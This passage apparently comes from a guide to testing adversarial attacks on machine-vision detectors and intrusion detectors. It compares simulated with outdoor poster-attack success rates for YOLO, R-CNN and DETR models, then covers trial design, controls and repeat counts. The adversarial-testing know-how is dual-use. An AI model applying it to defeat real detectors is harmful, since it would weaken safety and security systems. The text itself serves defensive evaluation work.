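| YOLO v4 | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLO v5 | 82.2% | 92% |
| YOLO v11 | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.9% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 42.0% | 99% |

The simulation was within 15 percentage points of the outdoor result for six of the detectors, but it was off by 57 points for DETR. The outdoor views were easier for the attack because they came from straight ahead. Even so, a tester who used the simulation to choose which detectors to try the poster on would have left out DETR, one of the most vulnerable.

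A manufacturer could start by using a program to quickly discard every change that the sensor cannot record or the network cannot carry. It could then simulate the rest over the expected distances, angles and lighting, and calculate the chance that the whole product fails rather than the chance of an error on a single frame. The physical trials should include the strongest few candidates and at least one from each type of attack, even a type that did badly in simulation. They also need an unaltered object and one with a plain or random pattern as controls.

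The number of repeats should depend on the success rate the manufacturer wants to rule out. An attack that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, and one that fails 30 times in a row could have a rate of up to 10%, by the same calculation as for the cars. Once an attack succeeds, the manufacturer can stop repeating it and use the remaining time for other attacks or a fix.

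In a physical trial of an intrusion detector, the tester sends the altered attack across an isolated test network. The tester should record whether the detector raises an alarm and whether the attack still does the intended damage. If the slowed flood no longer overloads the server, the tester can remove it from the list of failures.
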